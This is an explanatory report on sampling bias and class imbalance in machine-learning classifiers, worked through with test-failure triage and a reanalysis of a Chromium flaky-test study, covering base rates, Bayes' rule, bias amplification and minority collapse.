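# Sampling Bias in Training Data: When Matching Real-World Rates Skews a Model, with Test-Failure Triage as the Example

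## Base rates, training samples and test-failure triage

Sampling bias in training data is a mismatch between the examples that a machine-learning model learns from and the examples that would suit its job. It is easiest to see in a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The builders collect a training set of past cases, each with features (the text or measurements the program receives) and a label (the class that a person or procedure has given it). A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual routine, in which the builders also hold some data back. They compare candidate models on validation data and leave the test data alone until the end,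 so that the final score comes from cases that played no part in building the model.

A training set contains information about what members of each class look like and, whether or not anyone intended it, how common each class is. A class's base rate is its share of cases in the setting where the model will be used. The training mix is the share of each class in the training set. Matching the training mix to the base rates, which is the obvious policy, can produce a model that neglects the cases its builders cared about.

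### Two things called sampling bias

In statistics, a biased sample is one that differs from the population because of how it was collected. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data gathered through a smartphone app, which will miss many older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, has a similar problem, since about 45% of its images come from the United States and 1% from China. In principle, the fix in such cases is to collect a sample that matches the population, though that can be expensive.

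The other complaint can apply even when the sample matches real-world rates exactly. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the true population, a model trained on a faithful sample will still probably be less reliable for that group, because it has seen so few of its members. They also describe a "historical bias" that would remain even with flawless measurement and sampling. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women depends on what the results are for, which better sampling can't settle. So "the data are biased" can mean that the sample has the wrong proportions, which more faithful sampling would fix, or that its proportions are right but lead to behaviour nobody wants, which needs a different remedy.

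The word "representative" is ambiguous in the same way. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a sample that is a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion, from one that covers the population by including every relevant group in any proportion. They read 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine-learning conference in 2021 and found appeals to coverage in 66 and to the miniature in 15 (a paper could contain both). *Predictive Representativity* (2025) lists another sense, common in epidemiology, in which whether a sample is representative depends on the question being studied.

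Coverage may require oversampling, which means taking more cases from a small group than its share of the population would give. This is a deliberate sampling bias, and survey statisticians use it routinely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a US study of suicide attempts that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, then weighted the answers so that the totals matched the civilian population. The weighting works because the surveyors know how far they distorted the sample, which is usually unknown when the bias is accidental.

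### What a failed test can mean

Software testing is a good example because the classes are easy to state and their rates can be extremely lopsided. An automated test is a small program that runs a piece of software and checks the result. Unit tests exercise one component alone, while integration tests exercise several together. Under continuous integration, developers often merge their changes into a shared codebase, and a server builds the software and reruns the tests each time to catch changes that break something that used to work. A failure can hold up a lot of work. At Google, a failed integration test blocks a code change until somebody resolves it, according to *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026). The pipeline that delivers the cloud version of SAP's HANA database has 64 steps, and an error in any of them aborts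 the whole run, according to *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (Bui, Grintz and colleagues, 2026).

A test is meant to fail when the product has a defect, which this report calls a genuine failure. But a test can also fail because it is wrong or out of date, or because the network or a machine has broken down. The failure may also be flaky, meaning that it goes away when the same test runs again on the same code. *What Causes My Test Alarm?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2017) identifies seven causes of failure in two projects at Huawei, where developers fix product defects, testers repair test scripts, and equipment suppliers look into broken devices.

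Test-failure triage means deciding what caused a failure and so what to do about it. The standard first step is to rerun the test and treat the failure as flaky if the test now passes. The remaining failures have to go to the right people. At the telecommunications company TELUS, a ticket can wait up to 48 hours before a specialist team looks at it, and the delay grows if the ticket went to the wrong team first (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures*, 2025). Wrongly dismissing a failure can do more harm. In a study of the Firefox browser, Rahman and Rigby found that user-reported crashes rose dramatically when developers ignored failures of flaky tests. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites this result as a reason to judge each failure separately.

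The newest triage tools use large language models to read the logs and write a diagnosis in prose. Three experts judged that Google's tool, Auto-Diagnose, found the cause in 64 of 71 randomly chosen failures, and Google has since run it on 52,635 distinct tests. The underlying model was not trained on those tests' logs. Classes are still relevant, though. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026), six practitioners at the network-equipment maker Westermo reviewed such reports and suggested adding a classification of whether the failure came from the test framework or the device software. They also found the model's stated confidence hard to interpret because it was uncalibrated, meaning nobody had matched it to how often the model was right.

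How common each cause is depends heavily on where one looks. Product defects made up 58% of failures in one of the Huawei projects and 28% in the other, where faulty test scripts were the largest class at 47%. Gao, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Easy over Hard*, worked with 7,159 failures that testers had labelled by hand. Of these, 63.7% came from bugs, 23.2% from the environment, 11.7% from test scripts and 1.4% from third-party libraries. Flakiness varies even more:

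- In 61 open-source Java projects, Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, found that 13% of failures were flaky. Of the rest, 74% were product bugs.
- At TELUS a quarter of failed jobs were flaky.
- In the Chromium browser's tests, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, counted 1,833,831 flaky failures against 17,171 genuine ones.

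Some of this spread comes from the unit of counting, which readers need to know to interpret a base rate. The Java study counted failed runs of a whole test suite, TELUS counted failed jobs, and the Chromium study counted failures of individual tests, so one bad run could add hundreds of failures to the Chromium count.

### Ten thousand failures

Suppose a company's tests produce 10,000 failures, and someone has found the true cause of each. The numbers are invented, but the share of defects is close to Chromium's.

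| Cause | Failures | Base rate | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaky | 9,000 | 90% | Rerun the test and carry on |
| Infrastructure fault | 700 | 7% | Send to the infrastructure team |
| Faulty test | 200 | 2% | Repair the test |
| Product defect | 100 | 1% | Report the bug to the developers |

Real categories overlap more than those in the table. "Flaky" describes how a failure behaves, while "infrastructure fault" describes its cause, and at TELUS many flaky failures had infrastructure causes. In the table, an infrastructure fault is one that persists when the test is rerun. Much of the arithmetic needs only two classes, the 100 defects (the rare class) and the 9,900 other failures.

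Now suppose a classifier flags 300 of the 10,000 failures as defects, and 80 of those flags are correct.

| | Flagged as defect | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Others | 220 | 9,680 | 9,900 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which is (80 + 9,680) / 10,000, or 97.6%. Recall is the share of actual defects that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 300, or about 27%. A developer who works through the flagged failures will find a defect in roughly one of every four and will miss 20 defects, but the classifier is still very useful because the developer reads 300 logs instead of 10,000.

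A constant predictor gives every case the same answer. One that never predicts "defect" is right about all 9,900 other cases and wrong about all 100 defects, so its accuracy is 99%, 1.4 points higher than the useful tool's. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it never flags anything. The accuracy paradox is that such a model can have higher accuracy than a useful one. Google's machine-learning course illustrates this with the same 1% rate and calls such a model "useless".

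The paradox also appears in real triage data. In the first Huawei project, a rule that always answers "product defect" would have an accuracy of 58.19%, because defects were the most common class. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that compares each new log with old ones, and its accuracy on that project was 58.3% (leaving out the first day, which supplied its initial history). The tool had learned a fair amount despite barely beating the rule, as its area under the curve (AUC) shows. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The tool reached 0.71 for product defects and 0.77 for obsolete tests, but 0.50 for environment problems, of which the project had only 19 examples.

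### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between base rates and evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a defect are the number of defects for each failure of another kind. In the example they are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99, before anyone has opened a log. Write D for "defect", O for "other" and E for some piece of evidence, such as a message in the log. The share of all failures that are defects and show E is P(E | D) × P(D), where P(E | D) is the share of defects that show E. The share that are something else and show E is P(E | O) × P(O). Dividing one by the other gives

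$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid O)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(O)}$$

The posterior odds (after seeing the evidence) equal the prior odds (before seeing it) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio depends only on how probable the evidence is in each class, so base rates affect the posterior odds only through the prior odds.

The classifier's flag can serve as the evidence. It appears on 80% of defects and on 220 of the 9,900 other failures, about 2.2%, so its likelihood ratio is 36. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 36 gives odds of 36 to 99, or a probability of about 27%, which is the same as the precision. If 58% of failures are defects, as in the first Huawei project, the same flag gives a posterior probability of about 98%. This assumes prior shift, meaning that defects and other failures each look the same in both settings and only their rates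 differ. Two real projects would also differ in other ways.

The prior odds also determine how strong the evidence must be before a defect becomes the more likely explanation. At odds of 1 to 99, the evidence must be more than 99 times as common among defects as among other failures. An error message that appears in 60% of defects and 1% of other failures is strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to 60 to 99, a probability of about 38%. A classifier that always picks the more likely class will label such a failure "not a defect", which is the right choice if all mistakes are equally bad.

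## Why training at the real rates can skew a model

### When the base rates are the right guide

A good argument for training at the real rates is that a model trained on a faithful sample learns to estimate p, the probability that a failure is a defect given everything in its log. A classifier makes the fewest mistakes by always picking the likelier answer, so it should flag a failure only when p is above 0.5. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier.

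The argument holds only if the training set contains enough cases of every class for the model to estimate p well. The estimates must also be calibrated for each kind of failure, not just overall. A model that gives all 10,000 failures in the running example a 1% chance of being a defect is right on average but doesn't distinguish one failure from another. Finally, a missed defect must do as much harm as a false alarm, and the rates must stay the same once the model is in use. If all these conditions hold, a team has no reason to change the training mix.

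### The base rate is part of the score

An error message that appears in 60% of defects and 5% of other failures has a likelihood ratio of 12. Among the 10,000 failures, 60 defects and 495 others contain the message, so a failure with the message has a 10.8% chance (60 in 555) of being a defect. In a balanced training set with 5,000 failures of each kind, the likelihood ratio is still 12, but 3,000 defects and 250 others would contain the message, so the chance would be 92.3%. With a threshold of 0.5, a model that has perfectly learned the first set dismisses every failure with this message, and a model that has perfectly learned the balanced set flags every one.

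Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \log \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid O)} + \log \frac{P(D)}{P(O)}$$

For the message, the first term on the right is 2.48. The second is −4.60 at the real rates and zero in the balanced set. Two clues of this strength in a log, if they occur independently within each class, add up to 4.97, which just outweighs the base rate and gives a probability of 59%.

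Since the base-rate term is the same for every failure, changing the training mix moves all the scores up or down together without changing their order. A threshold of 0.5 in the balanced set picks out the same failures as a threshold of 1% at the real rates. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, prove that for exact probabilities a change of mix is always equivalent to a change of threshold, so it can't increase the number of rare cases found for a given share of false alarms. When they tested logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, training mixes with 3% to 50% rare cases gave almost identical results.

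The score of 10.8% is therefore correct. The balanced model's 92.3% would mislead anyone who took it literally, since about nine in ten real failures with this message are not defects. But the condition that both kinds of error are equally bad does not hold here. Flagging all 555 failures means reading 495 logs unnecessarily to find 60 defects, which is worthwhile for a team that would read nine logs to avoid missing one defect.

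The proof also weakens the case for changing the training mix, because moving the threshold would be simpler. A different mix is worth the trouble only if it changes what the model learns about each class.

### From a tendency to a rule

Suppose the message is the only useful feature in the logs. The other 9,445 failures include 40 defects, so each has a 0.4% chance of being one. No failure has a 50% chance of being a defect, so the classifier labels all 10,000 "not a defect", even though 1% of them are defects.

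The probabilities still add up to the correct total of 100 defects over all the failures. The classifier loses that total when it replaces each probability with the most likely answer. It could keep the proportions by answering "defect" at random for 10.8% of the failures with the message, but then it would be wrong about roughly 107 of them instead of 60. A classifier that makes the fewest possible mistakes can therefore have outputs much more lopsided than its training data.

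Fairness researchers call a related effect bias amplification, in which a model's predictions link a group to a label more strongly than the training data do. The best-known demonstration is in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which used a model trained on imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and the people or things taking part. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training set, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new pictures. They were 87.8% of the people tuning something in the training set and 100% in the predictions. Over 212 activities, the majority gender's share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had more than 70%.

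Later work complicates this result. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) reanalyzed the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for COCO, a second collection of pictures with about 2.5 times as many men as women. They found that the original measure could link an object to men just because men were common throughout the collection. For example, it classed ovens as male because men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, although that is well below men's share of the whole collection. The measure also combined errors in predicting objects with errors in predicting gender. Keyboards had seemed to become more male because the model mistook women near keyboards for men, but it actually predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men.

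Wang and Russakovsky's most useful finding for classifier builders is that moving the threshold can remove almost all of the measured amplification. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the threshold until the two shares matched, amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The remedy that Zhao and colleagues had designed to reduce amplification lowered it to 0.021. In this case, at least, most of the measured amplification came from the step that turns scores into answers.

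The rate in the training data can also be hard to measure. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compares occupations in pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with those in its training data. Training captions are worded differently from users' prompts, and the measured amplification depends on which captions are used for the comparison.

If all mistakes are equally bad, choosing the most likely answer is still reasonable. It causes problems when people count the outputs to estimate rates, or when the mistakes all fall on one group. A manager who estimated the defect rate from the classifier's answers would conclude that the product had no defects. In automated scoring of students, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) traces amplification to two uneven errors. English learners get too many undeserved low scores, and other students get too many undeserved high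 ones. The paper attributes this to under-represented students having little influence on training, which is a problem with the learning itself and not just with the threshold.

### Few examples, small gradients

Most learning algorithms minimise an average loss. The loss on one example grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, and is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. If 100 of 10,000 failures are defects, the defects supply 1% of the terms in the average. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the average loss (the gradient), then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that loss.

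In logistic regression, each example contributes p − y to the gradient for the model's intercept, where p is the predicted probability of a defect and y is 1 for a defect and 0 for anything else. If training starts with p at 0.5 for every failure, the 9,900 other failures contribute 4,950, which lowers the intercept, and the 100 defects contribute −50, which raises it. The scores fall until p reaches 1%, where the contributions are 99 and −99 and cancel out. At this point the model gives every failure the same score and is 99% accurate.

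It still has to learn that the error message matters. If a share π of the training set consists of defects, the average gradient for the message at this stage is

$$\pi(1-\pi) \times (0.60 - 0.05)$$

which is about 0.0054 at the real rates and 0.1375 in a balanced set. With steps of the same size, the balanced model starts learning the message about 25 times as fast.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse this delay for a much broader range of models. They split the loss into a majority part and a minority part, then compare the points where training on the majority alone can settle with the points where training on all the data can settle. When the minority part is small enough, each point of one kind lies close to a point of the other. Training can get near a solution that ignores the minority and then progress very slowly, because the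 gradients there are tiny.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. They cut one class to 50 pictures, about 0.1% of the total, and trained ResNet-18, a common neural network. Accuracy on the rare class stayed close to zero for about 60 passes through the data. Reaching 90% on that class took nearly four times as long as reaching 90% overall. The ratio was about two and a half for the largest network they tried and five and a half for one of the smallest. The delay also appeared with AdamW, a training method that adapts its step sizes, and with XGBoost, which builds decision trees instead of a neural network.

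A team that stops training when overall accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much about defects. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but most of their figures are for accuracy on the training pictures, and a network can memorise 50 pictures without learning to recognise new ones.

### How many rare cases are enough

Even a model trained to completion can underestimate the probability of rare events. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes this problem in political science. The data covered 303,814 pairs of countries, each observed in a single year, only 1,042 of which were at war.

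They explain the bias by picturing cases lined up by some measurement, with most of the rare ones towards the right. Thousands of common cases show clearly how far right that class extends, but five rare cases give little indication of how far left theirs extends. The leftmost of the five will almost always lie to the right of the leftmost rare case that could occur. A boundary drawn between the two samples therefore ends up too far to the right, and the model underestimates the probability of rare events.

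For a simple model with one feature, King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the error in the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of the log-odds:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\bar{\pi} - 0.5}{n\,\bar{\pi}(1-\bar{\pi})}$$

Here n is the number of cases and π̄ is the share of rare ones. When π̄ is small, this comes to about −0.5 divided by the number of rare cases. Two defects among 200 failures would make the estimated odds about 22% too low. The odds would be about 5% too low with 10 defects among 1,000 failures and about 0.5% too low with 100 among 10,000, even though the base rate is 1% each time.

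Models with more features should do worse because they have more to estimate. King and Zeng also ran simulations that compared ordinary logistic regression with a corrected version. With 500 cases, 1.1% of them rare events, the largest gap between the two models' probabilities averaged about 4 percentage points. With 20,000 cases, 0.15% of them (about 30) rare events, the gap was still 1.8 points. They expect their corrections to matter most when there are fewer than a few thousand cases and events make up less than about 5% of them.

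The statistician Paul Allison thinks many researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from this work. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) argues that the problem is having too few rare cases, and that their small share of the data is harmless in itself. He considers 20 rare cases in 1,000 a problem, but thinks 200 in 10,000 may be fine and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty.

A large project may well meet the condition about ample data. By King and Zeng's formula, the bias would be negligible with the 17,171 genuine failures in the Chromium data. But the formula assumes independent cases. If one bad change breaks 300 tests, the training data contains 300 examples of the same defect, so the number of separate defects is a better guide to whether there is enough data.

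### When rare classes merge

Triage often involves more than two classes, in which case rare classes can also become hard to tell apart. The last layer of a neural network usually contains a vector (a list of numbers) for each class. The earlier layers turn each input into a vector, and the network picks the class whose vector matches it best. When the classes are equally common and training runs for long enough, the class vectors tend to spread out until the angle between every pair is equal and as wide as possible. The vectors for all the examples in a class also become nearly identical, which is why researchers call this neural collapse.

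Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens when some classes are much larger than others. They modeled only the network's last layer and let its input vectors take any values within a limit on their average size. As the size ratio between large and small classes grew, the last layer's vectors for the small classes moved closer together, and past a certain ratio they were identical. The researchers called this minority collapse. For any input, such a network gives all the small classes equal probability.

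The cause is again the average loss. Common classes supply most of it, so training lowers the average most by using the limited room to keep common classes apart. Ordinary networks have a similar limit because of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Fang and colleagues trained two types of network on two sets of pictures and saw the same merging. In a further test, they kept the rare classes at five or six pictures each and added pictures only to the common ones. When the common classes were 1,000 times as large, accuracy on the rare classes had fallen.

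Fang and colleagues proved the merging only for the limit of infinite imbalance and found the finite turning point by computation. In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023), Hong and Ling then worked out exactly where that point lies in a similar simplified model. They also argue that imbalance matters less as the sample grows, which agrees with Allison's point, though the experiment with five or six pictures suggests that the rare classes need more examples too. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, where a network learns to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart.

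Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that averaging causes the uneven spread, in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*. They averaged the loss within each class first and then across classes, a form of reweighting that counts every class equally. In theory this restores the even spread at any degree of imbalance. In one of their experiments, the largest class had 100 times as many pictures as the smallest. The cosines of the angles between classes varied over a range of about 0.4 with the ordinary average, and less than 0.024 with the class-by-class average. These results measure geometry on training data, and an even spread doesn't guarantee that the network will recognise new members of a class that had only a handful of training examples.

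In the running example, a collapsed network might separate flaky failures from the rest but not faulty tests from product defects. It would give the latter two equal probabilities for every log, so the probabilities couldn't be calibrated for each kind of failure. If the only classes were "defect" and "other", defects would have no second rare class to merge with.

### Shortcuts

A common class also gives a model easy ways to reduce its loss. Suppose one test suite produces 3,000 of the 10,000 failures and only 10 of those are defects. The suite's name is about three times as common among other failures as among defects, so a model can reasonably use it. If the name and the error message occur independently within each class, a failure from this suite that contains the message has about a 3.9% chance of being a defect, down from 10.8% based on the message alone.

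The model may give the name more weight than that. A suite's name is the same in every log, while the signs of a real defect may differ each time and take many examples to learn. The evidence that models favour easy features this way comes from pictures, not test logs. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) sorted pictures into two classes and inverted some of them, like photographic negatives. They controlled how strongly inversion correlated with class. At one setting, 20% of the pictures in one class were inverted, compared with 80% in the other. Inversion had nothing to do with what a picture showed, but a network could detect it almost perfectly.

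When inversion and class were partly linked, the trained networks consistently exaggerated the link. They did so mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class, and in those cases the exaggeration was strong early in training. When the class was easier to recognise, the networks understated the link at first. Very small and very large networks both exaggerated more than medium-sized ones. The small ones probably did so because they could learn only the easy feature. Hall and colleagues suspect that the large ones used inversion to become more confident in answers they already had.

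A triage model that relied on suite names like this would give too little probability to the 10 defects in the flaky suite, which breaks the condition that scores be calibrated for each kind of failure. Its overall accuracy would barely drop, because 2,990 of that suite's 3,000 failures aren't defects. Even a model that gave the name the right weight would become inaccurate once somebody repaired the flaky tests. Most of the suite's remaining failures might then be defects, and the model would keep scoring them too low until it was retrained.

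## What happened when classifiers sorted Chromium's test failures

Haben and colleagues' February 2023 study of the Chromium browser gives enough detail to check whether base rates alone explain why a triage model misses most genuine failures. Its models are simple by current standards, but the causes of their mistakes don't depend much on the type of model.

### The data and the first model

Chromium's servers run about 200,000 tests on each build, a version of the browser that includes one or more new changes. If a test fails, the server reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the server marks the test as flaky and lets the build pass. If every rerun fails, the build fails and developers have to investigate. Haben and colleagues counted these failures as genuine, although some may have come from flaky tests that happened to fail every time.

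The dataset covers 10,000 consecutive builds from one group of Linux tests over nine months of 2022. Of the 1.85 million failures, 17,171 (about 0.9%) were genuine. Every build had flaky failures, from an average of 178 tests per build, but only 2,415 builds had a genuine one.

Earlier researchers had tried to avoid reruns by using the words in a test's code to predict whether it was flaky, and they often reported accuracy above 95%. This might work because tests that wait for something are more likely to run out of time. For example, one Chromium test whose code contains the command `waitUntilDone` timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds when the server ran it again. Haben and colleagues trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on counts of the words in each test's code. They trained it on the first 8,000 builds and tested it on the last 2,000,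 so it had to predict later failures from earlier data.

### High precision, few genuine failures caught

The model's answers for the last 2,000 builds were as follows.

| | Model answers "genuine" | Model answers "flaky" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine failures | 552 | 1,768 | 2,320 |
| Flaky failures | 2,435 | 215,068 | 217,503 |

Haben and colleagues calculated a precision of 99.2% (215,068 of 216,836) and a recall of 98.9% (215,068 of 217,503) for the flaky class. These figures are as good as those in the earlier research. But the model also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 genuine failures (76.2%) as flaky.

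A predictor that labeled every failure "flaky" would have a precision of 98.9% (217,503 out of 219,823) and a recall of 100%. Its accuracy would also be 98.9%, compared with 98.1% for the model. Nearly all of the model's precision therefore comes from the base rate.

A more informative measure is how much each prediction changes the probability that a failure is genuine, which is 1.06% beforehand. If the model labels a failure "genuine", the probability rises to 18.5%, so the model has learned something. If it labels the failure "flaky", the probability falls only to 0.82%. A team that used the model to decide which failures to ignore would be relying on the "flaky" label, which adds almost no information.

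The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a common way to summarise a table like this in one number. It's 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers unrelated to the truth and −1 for answers that are always wrong. With "flaky" as the positive class, TP and TN are the flaky and genuine failures that the model gets right, FP is the genuine failures it dismisses, and FN is the flaky failures it calls genuine. The formula is

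$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For this model, the result is

$$\frac{215{,}068 \times 552 - 1{,}768 \times 2{,}435}{\sqrt{216{,}836 \times 217{,}503 \times 2{,}320 \times 2{,}987}} \approx 0.20$$

If a classifier always predicts the same class, the formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives 0/0, which people usually treat as zero. The MCC can therefore be used to detect a weakness that isn't visible in precision and recall for the flaky class.

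When the MCC is positive, it equals the square root of the product of two differences. The first is the share of genuine failures that the model calls genuine minus the share of flaky failures that it calls genuine (23.8% − 1.1%). The second is the probability that a failure is genuine when the model calls it genuine minus the probability that it is genuine when the model calls it flaky (18.5% − 0.8%). Their product is 0.04, so the MCC is 0.20. The MCC is therefore higher when a model finds more genuine failures and raises fewer false alarms, but it doesn't account for how much harm either kind of mistake does.

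### Why base rates are only part of the cause

Although 99% of failures were flaky, the model can't have learned from its training mix that "flaky" is usually the right answer, because Haben and colleagues trained it on tests, not failures. Its training set contained 8,857 flaky tests, 910 tests that had failed genuinely and 69,159 tests that had passed, so only 11% of the examples were flaky. The forest then balanced the classes by giving each tree equal numbers of both. Haben (2023) reports in *Test Flakiness Prediction Techniques for Evolving Software Systems* that the team also created synthetic examples of the smaller class.

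The choice of examples for the "not flaky" class is a more likely cause. Passing tests made up 98.7% of that class, and Haben and colleagues had removed any that failed during the 10,000 builds. The model could therefore do well in training by distinguishing flaky tests from tests that never failed. That distinction is of little use in triage, where every test has just failed. This mismatch probably explains many of the 1,305 dismissed failures (56.2% of all genuine failures) that came from tests with no history of flakiness.

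The other 463 dismissed failures came from tests that had been flaky during the training period. They show why predicting flaky tests is different from predicting flaky failures. A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code, but not all of its failures are flaky. It can fail on Monday because a server was slow and on Tuesday because a code change broke the browser. Of the 2,343 Chromium tests that failed genuinely at least once, 897 (38%) also had flaky failures in other builds.

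A team that ignored every flaky test would miss real defects, even if it identified those tests perfectly. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with genuine failures (73%), every genuine failure came from a test that was flaky in some other build, so the team would have had no warning.

The features were also inadequate. The model received only the words in a test's code. Unless somebody edited the test between Monday and Tuesday, the model had to give both failures the same score, so no training mix or threshold could have separated them.

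How serious this problem is depends partly on whether the failures that Haben and colleagues counted as genuine really were. In an earlier study of Chromium, *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2021), much of the same team suspected that reruns had mislabelled persistent failures in tests that had recently been flaky, and removed those failures. They were only 0.13% of all the failures, but they numbered over a thousand, and the final data contained just 1,769 genuine failures. In the 2023 study, Haben and colleagues kept such failures and took them as evidence that flaky tests catch real defects. They acknowledge that some of these failures could be flaky, and a fixed number of reruns can't settle whether they are.

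The 76.2% is the share of failures that the model missed, although the 2023 paper describes it as the share of defects missed. One build had 579 tests with genuine failures. If a defect breaks ten tests, developers may need to see only one of the failures to find it. The share of defects missed could therefore be lower than 76.2%, or higher if most of the failures that the model caught had the same few causes.

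### Training on failures instead

Haben and colleagues next trained two models on individual failures. The code-only model still used only the words in each test's code. The run-data model also used the duration of the failed run and the test's flake rate, the share of the previous 35 builds in which the test was flaky. Both training sets still included passing runs among the "not flaky" examples.

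They also tried a rule that needs no machine learning and treats a failure as flaky if the test has been flaky before. Its precision was 99.8%, higher than any model's, and its recall was 87.8%. The rule should miss about 20% of the genuine failures, because 463 of them came from tests with a history of flakiness.

The table below compares all these approaches on the last 2,000 builds. The approximate counts come from the published percentages and class totals, and the rule's MCC is calculated from its counts.

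| Approach | Genuine failures caught | Share missed | False alarms | Precision for "flaky" | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "flaky" | 0 | 100% | 0 | 98.9% | undefined |
| Trained on tests | 552 | 76.2% | 2,435 | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| Flaky before, so flaky now | about 1,857 | about 20% | about 26,500 | 99.8% | about 0.21 |
| Trained on failures, code only | about 1,849 | 20.3% | about 18,900 | 99.7% | 0.25 |
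| Trained on failures, with run data | about 1,339 | 42.3% | about 2,800 | 99.5% | 0.42 |

Training on failures clearly helped. Compared with the test-trained model, the run-data model caught about 790 more genuine failures and raised only about 390 more false alarms. The code-only model is harder to judge because it caught still more genuine failures but raised far more false alarms. Its recall for flaky failures was 91.3%, so it wrongly flagged 8.7% of 217,503, or about 18,923. The run-data model's recall was 98.7%, which leaves about 2,828 false alarms. The exchange rate between the two models is therefore

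$$\frac{18{,}923 - 2{,}828}{1{,}849 - 1{,}339} = \frac{16{,}095}{510} \approx 32$$

The code-only model raises about 32 extra false alarms for each extra genuine failure it catches. A team should prefer it if missing a genuine failure is more than 32 times as bad as dealing with a false alarm. Over 2,000 builds, it raises about nine false alarms per build, compared with one or two for the other model. Nine may be too many if a developer has to investigate each one. But the server could instead rerun only the failures that the code-only model flags, which are about 9% of the total, and still find roughly 80% of the genuine failures.

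The run-data model has a higher MCC than the code-only model, 0.42 compared with 0.25, even though it misses twice as many genuine failures. Its flags are right 32% of the time, compared with 9% for the code-only model, and this gain raises the MCC more than the loss of 510 genuine failures lowers it. A team that considers a missed defect 100 times as bad as a false alarm would be better served by the code-only model, despite its lower MCC. The test-trained model and the simple rule have almost the same MCC, although the test-trained model misses 76% of genuine failures and the simple rule misses about 20%.

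The run-data model may have missed more genuine failures partly because it used the flake rate. Of the tests that failed genuinely, 45% had been flaky at least once in the previous 35 builds, so their flake rates would make these failures look flaky too. Haben and colleagues didn't test the flake rate and the run duration separately, so their results can't confirm this. They also compared the models at only one setting each. With a lower threshold for calling a failure genuine, the run-data model might have caught as many genuine failures as the code-only model with fewer false alarms.

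Haben and colleagues concluded that none of these models was ready for use at Chromium.

### Evidence from other data

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on another company's failures. The conference version, *The Importance of Accounting for Execution Failures when Predicting Test Flakiness* (2024), reports the same main result, but it is also about Chromium.

In the team's own 2021 study, by contrast, a random forest reached an MCC of 0.96 on Linux failures. That model also used error logs and stack traces, which list the steps a program was carrying out when it failed. These can differ between two failures of the same test, so they address a weakness of the 2023 models. But the 2021 study removed the most ambiguous failures and split the rest at random, so the training and test data could both include the same test failing in the same way. A random split can make a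 large difference to the score. A model Haben trained to predict flaky tests in the 2022 Chromium data had an MCC of 0.77 with shuffled data and 0.52 when the test data came from later builds.

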